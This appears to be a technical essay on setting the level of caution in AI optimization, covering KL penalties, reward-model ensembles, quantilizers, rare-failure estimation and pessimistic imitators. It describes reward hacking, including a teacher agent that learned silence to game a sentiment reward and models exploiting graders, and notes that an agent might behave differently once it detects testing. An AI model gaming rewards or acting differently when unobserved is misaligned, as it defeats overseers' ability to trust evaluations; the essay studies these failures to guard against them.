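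Suppose an assistant receives equal numbers of creative requests and factual questions. The proxy scores of the base policy's answers follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation σ of 3 for creative requests and 1 for factual questions. A divergence of *D* nats from the base policy on a prompt raises the average score by at most σ√(2*D*). With 2 nats on each kind of prompt, the gains are 6 and 2, for an average of 4. A single β of 1.12 gives the same average divergence but allows 3.6 nats on creative requests and 0.4 on factual questions, for an average gain of 4.47. Equal divergence on both kinds of prompt therefore loses about a tenth of the gain possible at the same average divergence.

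### When proxy errors differ

That calculation counts only proxy reward. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 on both kinds of prompt, and the remaining variation in the creative scores is independent, normally distributed error. Then the proxy is exact on factual questions, but only a ninth of any gain in proxy reward on creative requests is real.

| Setting | Nats on creative requests | Nats on factual questions | Average proxy gain | Average true gain |
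|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| One β of 1.12 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
| β of 3.35 and 0.37 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.68 | 1.49 |

The single coefficient now does worst because it is too lax on creative requests, where most of the variation in scores is error, and too strict on factual questions. The best coefficients for the two differ by a factor of nine, but a designer who knew this could instead divide the creative scores by nine and keep a single β. One coefficient is therefore enough if the reward is already the best available estimate of the true reward in every situation, and varying the coefficient is a way to compensate if it isn't.

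Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that, even before any optimization, the chi-squared limit on a reward model's average error also grows when the mix of prompts in use differs from the mix in the labelled data. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the labelled data but 10% of actual use, the limit is 1.35 times as large, and changing β cannot reduce that factor.

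### Penalizing disagreement

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task. If its members disagree about an answer, at least some of them must be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, subtract this disagreement from the average score:

$$\tilde R(a)=\bar R(a)-w\,\frac1J\sum_{i=1}^{J}\big(R_i(a)-\bar R(a)\big)^2$$

*J* is the number of reward models, *R̄* is their average score, and a larger *w* is more conservative. Coste and colleagues, who write λ for *w*, also test a worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score and has no weight to set.

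For example, suppose five models all give one answer a 3, while another answer gets four 2s and a 9. The second answer has the higher average, 3.4, but its variance is 7.84, so the first answer wins once *w* exceeds about 0.05. Doubling every reward doubles the averages but quadruples the variances, so the designer must halve *w* to keep the behaviour the same.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels. With best-of-*n* sampling, neither the variance penalty nor the worst-case rule led to overoptimization, even at 12,500 samples, but simple averaging led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined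 with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Later work has looked for measures of uncertainty that are better founded or need less memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty from one existing reward model, because an ensemble needs more of both. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty from ensembles or from prompted language models.

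*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. One of its two approaches takes the worst case over distributions close to this one in KL divergence. If the original distribution is normal with variance *v*, and the penalty for departing from it is τ per nat, the worst case is the average reward minus *v*/(2τ). This is the same variance penalty with *w* = 1/(2τ), so the designer has to choose τ instead of *w*.

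### Varying β by example or by token

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, vary β in direct preference optimization. They found that a small β worked better when the two answers in a training pair were close in quality, and a larger one when the preferred answer was much better. With close pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced one model's win rate from 42% to 33%. Their rule for pair *i* is

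$$\beta_i=\beta_0\,[1+\alpha\,(M_i-M_0)]$$

*M*ᵢ is the difference in reward that the model in training implies between the two answers, and *M*₀ is a running average of these differences. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and *M*₀ = 1, a difference of 3 gives β = 0.2 and a difference of −1 gives β = 0. Any lower difference, which a badly mislabelled pair can produce, gives a negative β.

When 40% of the pairs had a large difference in quality, the win rate was 29% with a fixed β and 17% with a separate β for each pair. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers. Setting one β for each training batch, based on the average difference in that batch, gave a win rate of 35%. Some averaging therefore seems necessary when the signal is noisy.

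Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, vary the penalty within an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and they weight each token's contribution to the KL penalty by how certain the base model was at that point:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{certainty}(s)^m\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right]$$

Certainty is 1 when the base model gives all its probability to one token and 0 when every token is equally likely. A larger exponent *m* weakens the penalty more where the base model is unsure. At *m* = 10, a certainty of 0.87 reduces the penalty to about a quarter of its full strength.

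They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums. The model failed mainly at a few tokens where it had to depart from what it had learned. With the weighted penalty, it learned to get these tokens right and did significantly better than with a standard KL penalty. The advantage held over a wide range of exponents, but the researchers tested the method only on this kind of task.

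This rule makes the agent less cautious where the base model is uncertain, while an ensemble penalty makes it more cautious where the reward models are uncertain. Both can be sensible. An uncertain base model offers little guidance, so the agent loses little by departing from it, provided the reward is reliable. In the addition task, the reward was exact because a program could check the sum. A learned reward model may be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, so relaxing the penalty there could be a mistake.

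### Learning every pessimism level

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one critic that takes the failure probability δ as an input:

$$Q(s,a,\delta)=\text{the largest } q \text{ such that } \Pr[Q^*(s,a)\ge q]\ge 1-\delta$$

*Q*\* is the action's true value if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. In the simplest version, the training target subtracts a margin of the same form as Hoeffding's, multiplied by a coefficient α. Once deployed, the agent compares the predictions at each δ with the rewards it receives and favours the levels of δ whose predictions are most accurate.

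The first experiment used a grid with lava. The agent slipped 30% of the time in the logged data but only 15% of the time in the test, which made a risky shortcut worthwhile. At larger values of α, conservative Q-learning kept to the longer route, while the adaptive agent learned to take the shortcut within ten attempts.

They also compared adjusting δ during play with fixing it in advance at the value that best fitted the log. The table shows scores over 17 Atari games with 95% confidence intervals, where 100 is the score of a standard algorithm that learns by playing.

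| Log | Fixed δ | Adjusted δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 56.2 (52.0–61.4) | 59.1 (51.8–65.6) |
| 5% sample | 105.9 (102.3–109.9) | 110.1 (101.2–117.4) |
| First 10%, from weaker play | 64.7 (62.7–67.9) | 77.8 (69.1–87.2) |

Only the last difference is clear. The agent also has to act before it can learn that it was too pessimistic or too optimistic, which is acceptable in a video game but may not be acceptable near real lava. Because it checks its predictions against the proxy, it would stay bold if a faulty sensor gave high readings.

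### What the designer still has to choose

Each of these methods replaces a fixed level of caution with a rule that sets the level based on a signal, and that rule has its own parameters.

| Method | Signal | Parameters left to set |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble penalty | Disagreement among reward models | *w*, number of models |
| Per-batch β | Average reward difference between paired answers | β₀, α |
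| Per-token penalty | Base model's certainty | β, *m* |
| Confidence-conditioned critic | Errors in predicting rewards | α |

The new parameters may still be easier to set than the old ones. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of *w* worked well, and they suggest that it may not need tuning. But they judged this with a gold model, and a designer without one has to assume that the same values work elsewhere.

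It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from adapting. Coste and colleagues made a fairly strong comparison by choosing the best KL coefficient for each method in their main reinforcement learning experiment. But Wu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for their data-filtering baseline, although their results show that the best fixed value depends on the data.

A more recent test is less favourable to adaptive penalties. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems and used five judges to select one. An uncertainty penalty, tuned on separate problems, selected a correct answer for 13 problems, and the plain average of the judges' scores did so for 12. None of the other weighting rules clearly beat the average either. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the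 test could have missed a modest benefit.

### Errors that the signal misses

If all five reward models give a wrong answer a 5 because it sounds confident, their disagreement is zero and no value of *w* helps. The worst-case rule also gives it a 5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles failed to prevent because their members shared the same errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they didn't eliminate the problem.

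Afrin and Shihab work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}$$

independent judges would. At *r* = 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. In one of their tests, four real judges were worth about 1.5. That may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in its scores looks like an error that the four judges share.

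They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the answer really were 2 points better.

Optimization makes both kinds of missed error worse. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 exploitable errors and the uncertainty estimate flags 99% of them. An agent that searches thoroughly can still exploit one of the other ten, so a high detection rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how often the optimized agent will exploit an error. Coste and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens. In training with noisy labels, the variance penalty limited the rise in disagreement to about 20%, compared with a 2.5-fold rise under simple averaging, but some overoptimization remained without a KL penalty.

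Better uncertainty estimates would help, but it isn't clear which method gives them. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four common methods on reward models of up to 32 billion parameters and found none consistently best. Gains from larger models diminished, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence. They did not test the estimates during reinforcement learning, where an agent would be searching for errors in the estimates.

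More conservatism in one stage of training can also cause problems in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained offline with a larger conservatism coefficient can hack their reward more when they are later trained online.

### Asking a person

Instead of acting more cautiously when uncertain, an agent can defer to a person. A simple rule is to ask when

$$\hat p\,L>c$$

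where *p̂* is the estimated probability that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of asking. If a harmful action costs 1,000 times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever *p̂* exceeds 0.1%. The person brings information that the reward models lack, which makes deferral more than another way to reweight their scores.

But the agent still decides when to ask. If *p̂* comes from disagreement among reward models, it will be low for errors the models share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. Using that uncertainty to choose which answers people label worked no better than choosing at random.

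A designer can therefore have people check a random sample of actions as well as the ones the agent is unsure about. If a shared error affects 2% of answers, 1,000 random checks would include about 20 examples of it. Measuring shared error precisely takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the error that search can exploit, using two independent outside measures of quality so that noise in one isn't mistaken for shared error. With 80 pairs of answers to the mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

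## Choosing a setting when the catastrophe has never been observed

A random check of 1,000 answers will probably reveal an error that affects 2% of them, but will almost certainly miss one that affects one in a million. Designers worry most about harms at least that rare, including some that have never happened, but every calibration method so far requires knowing something about these harms.

| Setting | What the designer must know | What ordinary data leave out |
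|---|---|---|
| Quantile size *q* | The base policy's average hidden cost, *k* | Disasters too rare to appear in the sample |
| Fitted KL coefficient β | A trusted judge's scores at several settings | Harms that the judge overlooks or the test never produces |
| Chi-squared coefficient | The proxy's correlation *r* with the true reward, and whether its errors have finite variance | Large errors on actions that the base policy rarely takes |
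| Impact weight λ | The least measured impact, κ, of any harmful action | Harmful actions that nobody has thought of |
| Pessimism level | Whether the truth lies in the ambiguity set | Hypotheses that the designer left out or made too improbable |
| Conformal target α | The loss from each decision | Harms that nobody recognizes, or that have yet to happen |

All six calibrations depend on the true reward of actions that are rare or absent in ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, allow the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount on actions the base policy rarely takes. Suppose a proxy matches the true reward except that it ignores a one-in-a-million disaster, which lowers the true reward by 10,000 times its ordinary standard deviation. The correlation between the two is about 0.1, but a sample without the disaster gives 1.

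Different evidence would help a designer choose the setting for each method. More clean records lower the upper limit on a disaster's contribution to *k*, but they don't help a designer find κ or a missing hypothesis. A designer could find κ by staging a harmful action and measuring its impact, but would have to think of the action first. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a guarantee that covers even events nobody can describe, but its bound depends on a prior probability that nobody can calculate.

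### How much a clean record proves

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion of why zero events don't imply zero risk. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of event-free trials needed to put the rate below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

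A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make a disaster 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy. To keep the probability below one in a million, the designer has to show that the base rate is below one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million samples from the base policy with no disaster among them. In general, a density-ratio cap of *C* and a tolerated probability of *t* require 3*C*/*t* such samples, and someone has to check each one carefully enough to recognize a disaster. With only 3 million samples, only imitation (*q* = 1) could be shown to meet the same tolerance.

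Limits on divergence require even more clean samples. A chi-squared budget of 99, which matches this quantilizer, would require about 300 trillion. Even after 300 million clean samples, an agent with the matching KL budget of 4.6 nats could still cause the disaster 28% of the time.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test should change someone's beliefs. With 520 harmful prompts, the size of a common benchmark, a clean result puts the harm rate below 0.57%. But it is very weak evidence for a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, because a clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of a given rate, compared with a rate half as high, only if the given rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur notes that the base rates for chemical, biological and nuclear harms are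 contested and largely unmeasured.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial. If an attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in Kaur's comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. This evidence helps show whether an attacker can elicit the harm, but to set *q* the designer needs to know how often the base policy causes it in ordinary use.

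Testing several settings can also give false reassurance. Suppose the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, ten times that at *q* = 0.1, and 100 times that at *q* = 0.01. A designer who runs 1,000 trials at each of the three settings has an 89% chance of seeing no disasters. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls such a result an *empty-tail artifact*. In its first analysis, the three lowest failure rates produced no real tool failures in any of 90 test conditions because there were too few trials.

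When a disaster takes several steps, testers can start the agent at each step and see whether it gets any further. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones, where the agent fails all ten tests at each one. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make only ten attempts before reaching the same limit.

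This assumes that the deployed agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Making the agent less conservative after the test could break that assumption, and any increases in the probability of passing each milestone would multiply together.

An agent may also behave differently when it detects a test. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary would want to wait until testing is over before manipulating the proxy. If an agent did this, a clean test record would be poor evidence of how it would behave in deployment, however many trials the record contained.

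### Making rare failures easier to count

Recent methods estimate the failure rates of language models from fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make a model less safe by altering its internal activations. They sample from the altered model and use importance weighting to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer.

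These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also sent each of 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

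The rates also depended heavily on wording. The model Phi-4 had an estimated five-in-a-trillion chance of answering one question about belittling someone because of their gender, but a 1.5-in-1,000 chance of answering a rewording with much the same meaning. A designer who estimated *p* from the first wording would set the density-ratio cap far too high.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer tends to refuse. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request when the less safe version has a large share, then extrapolate to a share of zero, which represents the original model alone. The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the share, though they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. The method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts to distinguish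 prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from prompts that produced none, but this doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) test estimators on probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their test builds on the Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. The estimators predict how often a small model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare token. Finding the true probabilities took about 4.3 billion samples for each kind of input, and the models had only one to four layers.

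Some estimators often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they never found an input that triggered them. Another tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best choice depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Underestimating *k* is worse for a quantilizer than overestimating it, so a designer choosing *q* might reasonably prefer the estimator that tends to overestimate.

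If a thirtyfold reduction carried over to the earlier example, the designer would still need 10 million samples, down from 300 million. The designer must also know which failure to look for and have a judge that recognizes it. The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Pernice and Aranguri also require a less safe model that fails in the same way as the original. If that model fails in other ways, their estimates will probably be too low.

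### Extrapolating from milder cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst query will be in a large deployment. They measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, *p*, which is its chance of producing the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

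$$\ln(\text{share of queries scoring above }\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast is 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

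When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, their method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the scores. The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Optimizing the agent also changes its answers, so a designer would have to forecast the base policy's risk and multiply it by the density-ratio cap.

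A designer could extrapolate from small harms to large ones in a similar way. Suppose a warehouse robot causes more than $10 of damage on 1% of trips, more than $100 on 0.1% and more than $1,000 on 0.01%. If the pattern continues, damage above $100,000 happens on one trip in a million. Each tenfold range of damage adds about 23 cents per trip to *k*. The total is 46 cents for damage from $10 to $1,000 and $1.15 if the range extends to $1 million, but the records don't show where the pattern ends.

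This extrapolation also assumes that small and large harms have similar causes. A robot that blocks a fire exit may contribute to deaths without damaging a crate, and we couldn't predict that from data on scratched crates.

### Stand-ins for the true reward or the disaster

A designer can use a larger reward model in place of the true reward, as many of the KL experiments do. Suppose an answer's true reward is its rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, except that one answer in a million does 1,000 units of harm and also gets the highest proxy score. If the larger model's scores leave out this harm, the average score for best-of-*n* is *n*/(*n* + 1), which keeps rising with *n*. The true average is about *n*/(*n* + 1) − 0.001*n*, which peaks at 0.94 when *n* = 31 and falls to about zero when *n* = 1,000. Even at *n* = 1,000, the harmful answer appears only about once in every 1,000 prompts, so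 a designer who reads a few hundred answers would probably miss it.

Designers can also plant failures. Overman and Bayati tested their overseers on coding tasks with an agent they had deliberately misaligned. Planted failures let a designer measure the impact of a harmful action and check whether anyone notices the loss. If a checker catches all 100 planted failures, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 3% for failures of that kind. But planted failures can't provide *k*, because the designer decides how often they occur. They also don't give a safe value of κ if real failures have less measured impact than the planted ones.

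A designer could also count a harmless event that resembles the catastrophe, such as the agent opening a fake password file left within its reach. The agent may do this often enough to give a usable rate at each setting. The designer then has to assume that settings that make the agent open the fake file more often also make real theft more likely. That could be wrong if the agent recognizes that the file is fake, or if the proxy gives a larger reward for using real passwords.

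With a mentor, nobody has to define harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent treats what has already happened under the mentor as precedent and is cautious about the rest. This helps when people can behave acceptably without being able to say exactly what makes their behaviour acceptable. But precedent can become outdated. Suppose a mentor often stacks crates against a door that later becomes a fire exit. The mentor would know to stop, but the guarantee doesn't cover the agent stacking crates there, because it applies only to events that have never happened.

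### Choosing with a prior over hidden cost

A designer who can't measure *k* can still assign probabilities to its possible values. For a quantilizer, the expected value of the guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[G(q)]=U(q)-\frac{\mathbb{E}[k]}{q}$$

because the guarantee is linear in *k*. Only the average of *k* matters, however uncertain the designer is. In the earlier example with evenly spread proxy scores, the best setting is now *q* = √(2𝔼[*k*]), or imitation if that exceeds 1.

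This affects how to combine expert opinions. Suppose five experts estimate *k* at 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The middle estimate gives *q* = 0.045. But if the designer considers the experts equally likely to be right, the expected value of *k* is the average of their estimates, 0.022, which gives *q* = 0.21. The most worried expert contributes 90% of that average, so the setting depends mostly on how much weight the designer gives that expert.

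The same happens with a continuous prior. Suppose *k* is at least 0.001 and exceeds *x* with probability (0.001/*x*)*ᵃ*. A smaller *a* makes very large hidden costs more likely.

| *a* | Median *k* | Chance that *k* exceeds 0.1 | Average *k* | Best *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0001% | 0.0015 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| 1.1 | 0.0019 | 0.63% | 0.011 | 0.15 |
| 1.01 | 0.0020 | 0.95% | 0.101 | 0.45 |
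| 1 | 0.0020 | 1% | Infinite | None |

The last three priors are almost impossible to tell apart by introspection. Few people could say whether they think the chance of a hidden cost above 0.1 is 0.63% or 0.95%, yet the best *q* is three times as large at 0.95%. At *a* = 1, the expected guarantee is minus infinity at every *q*, including imitation, so the calculation can't rank the settings.

Disaster-free data do not remove this dependence on the prior. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and 3,000 samples contain none. A designer who considered every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely before seeing the samples now estimates the disaster's probability at one in 3,000. Another designer, who started with a Beta(0.01, 1) prior, which gives an 87% chance that the probability is below one in a million, estimates it at one in 300,000. If disasters are the only hidden harm, the first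 designer chooses *q* = 0.26 and the second chooses *q* = 0.026. Ten times as many disaster-free samples would reduce both estimates about tenfold, but they would still differ by a factor of about 100.

Limiting the damage an agent can do, for example with database backups or spending limits on a bank account, may help more than refining the prior. If *a* = 1 but *k* can't exceed 1,000, the average is finite and the best *q* is 0.17. Raising the limit to a million changes the best *q* only to 0.20, so a rough limit is enough. The limit matters much more when *a* = 0.5. The best *q* is then 0.25 if *k* can't exceed 1 and 0.80 if it can't exceed 100. With a limit of 1,000, the best quantilizer is plain imitation, and even that has a negative expected guarantee, so the designer would do better not to run the agent if leaving it off is worth zero.

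## Whether a fixed setting stays safe as the optimizer improves

A designer who has found a safe setting for one agent may want to keep it when switching to a better model, a longer training run or more computing power. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on which of its inputs the improvement changes.

### Quantile sizes

Taylor's limit on hidden cost, *k*/*q*, doesn't depend on how well the agent searches. It allows for the worst case, in which all the hidden cost lies on the highest-scoring actions, so a better optimizer can't exceed it. The actual cost can still rise towards the limit. Suppose ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million actions, and *q* = 0.1. A weak agent that doesn't predict the disaster's high proxy reward ranks the action below the top tenth and discards it. A stronger agent predicts the reward correctly, ranks the action in the top tenth and causes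 the disaster ten times in a million actions. The weak agent's clean record would have been a misleading guide to the stronger agent's risk, although both agents stay within the limit.

The limit does change with the base policy. Suppose a developer quantilizes the answers of a language model and then replaces it with a more capable one. The new model writes software that people actually install, so its ordinary mistakes do more damage, and *k* rises from 0.005 to 0.02. In the example with evenly spread proxy scores, the guarantee at *q* = 0.1 falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The best *q* is now 0.2, which guarantees 0.80.

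With best-of-*n*, *n* sets both the amount of search and the degree of conservatism. A developer who raises *n* from 10 to 100 to search more also raises the density-ratio cap from 10 to 100.

### Impact weights

The safe weight for an impact penalty, *B*/κ, grows with *B*, the most that any action can gain. If every harmful action has an impact of at least 0.5, the designer needs λ = 4 for a weak agent that can gain at most 2, and λ = 20 for a stronger agent that can gain 10. With λ still at 4, a harmful plan with a gain of 10 and an impact of 0.5 would score 8 more than doing nothing.

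Raising λ to 20 may make the agent useless. A helpful action with a gain of 2 and an impact of 0.2 is worth taking at λ = 4 but not at λ = 20, unless its gain has grown too.

A better planner may also find harmful plans with less measured impact. If such a plan has an impact of 0.05, the safe weight rises to 200. Capping the reward keeps *B* fixed but doesn't stop the planner from finding such plans.

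Under attainable utility preservation, improving the agent can change the measured impact of an action it could already take. If a warehouse robot shoves a crate into a corner and can't pull it back out, the shove has a measured impact because it reduces what the robot can achieve. A robot with a stronger arm can retrieve the crate, so the same shove has almost no measured impact, even if the human workers still can't move the crate.

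### KL penalties and longer training

The KL-penalized optimum doesn't depend on search power either, but training may stop well short of it. In the earlier example with β = 0.04, the optimal policy used a one-in-a-billion trick 98.6% of the time. A training run that samples a million answers from the base policy has a 0.1% chance of finding the trick, while one that samples ten billion will almost certainly find it. So a coefficient that looks safe in a short run could fail in a longer one.

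Raising β after the model finds an exploit may remove most of the benefit of training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which a model trained without a KL penalty exploited the grader 49.8% of the time. A larger penalty suppressed the exploit but left accuracy within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's.

### Imitators that can't rule things out

The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit what such a model doesn't know about people.

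An agent that stays close to an imitator of people won't necessarily stay close to the people themselves. Suppose people never take a certain action, but their imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator's is only 0.01 nats. Yet an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the people.

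The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations, gives shorter programs more prior weight, and predicts with a weighted average. Let *U* be the agent's reward function, *E* an event that has never happened before, and *v* any value below the best the agent could achieve. Once *E* happens, some policy achieves more than *v* with a total divergence from the imitator, in bits, of at most about

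$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

*K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies its argument, ξ(*h*) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant.

This is because any program that fits the demonstrations can be given an extra instruction to switch to a high-reward policy once *E* happens. The addition takes Δ bits, so the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until *E* happens, so no demonstration can change their relative weight. Afterwards, at least that share of the imitator's belief predicts the high-reward policy, and the agent can adopt it with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee for pessimistic agents uses a similar construction, the doctored world, to restrain the agent, whereas here it gives the agent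 more freedom.

If Δ were 20 bits, for example, the agent would need 13.9 nats. That total would stay the same however long the agent then followed the new policy, and even if the people would never behave that way.

Adding demonstrations barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since they keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

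The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and a weak agent may be unable to find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour, which the researchers assume. No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they also tested a language model.

### The silent teacher

In the experiment, an agent played a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

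The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, but either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. They then built a policy that couldn't exceed a chosen KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each, and the agent's silence left room for many more of them. The agent used most of its budget at the start, and after that the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

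GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the average divergence per token was lower. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is low.

A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than one would expect from its budget. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't test whether high-reward policies are generally simple, and it covers only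 two budgets, with three or four runs each.

### An imitator that asks for help

The paper proposes replacing the ordinary imitator with a *pessimistic* one. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If three models give an action 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These minimum probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

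As long as the set of models contains the correct one, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the people it imitates do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to those people. Under any finite limit, the agent can't do something those people would never do.

The designer still has to decide which models are plausible by choosing a threshold α. The imitator keeps a model if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as probable. The correct model stays in the set with probability 1 − δ if α is below δ times that model's prior weight. Nobody knows that prior weight, but if it were one in a billion, α would have to be below 10⁻¹¹ for δ = 1%.

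The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time. However, nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator, and the researchers hesitate to recommend replacing it with an ensemble where catastrophe is possible. They also expect the restriction to limit how far the agent can surpass people.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives more reason for optimism about limiting the agent than about correcting its objective. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective causes catastrophe unless that objective contains an enormous amount of information about the true objective. But however little information is available, some combination of proxy objective and KL coefficient makes the agent do better than the best policy chosen without any information about the true objective.

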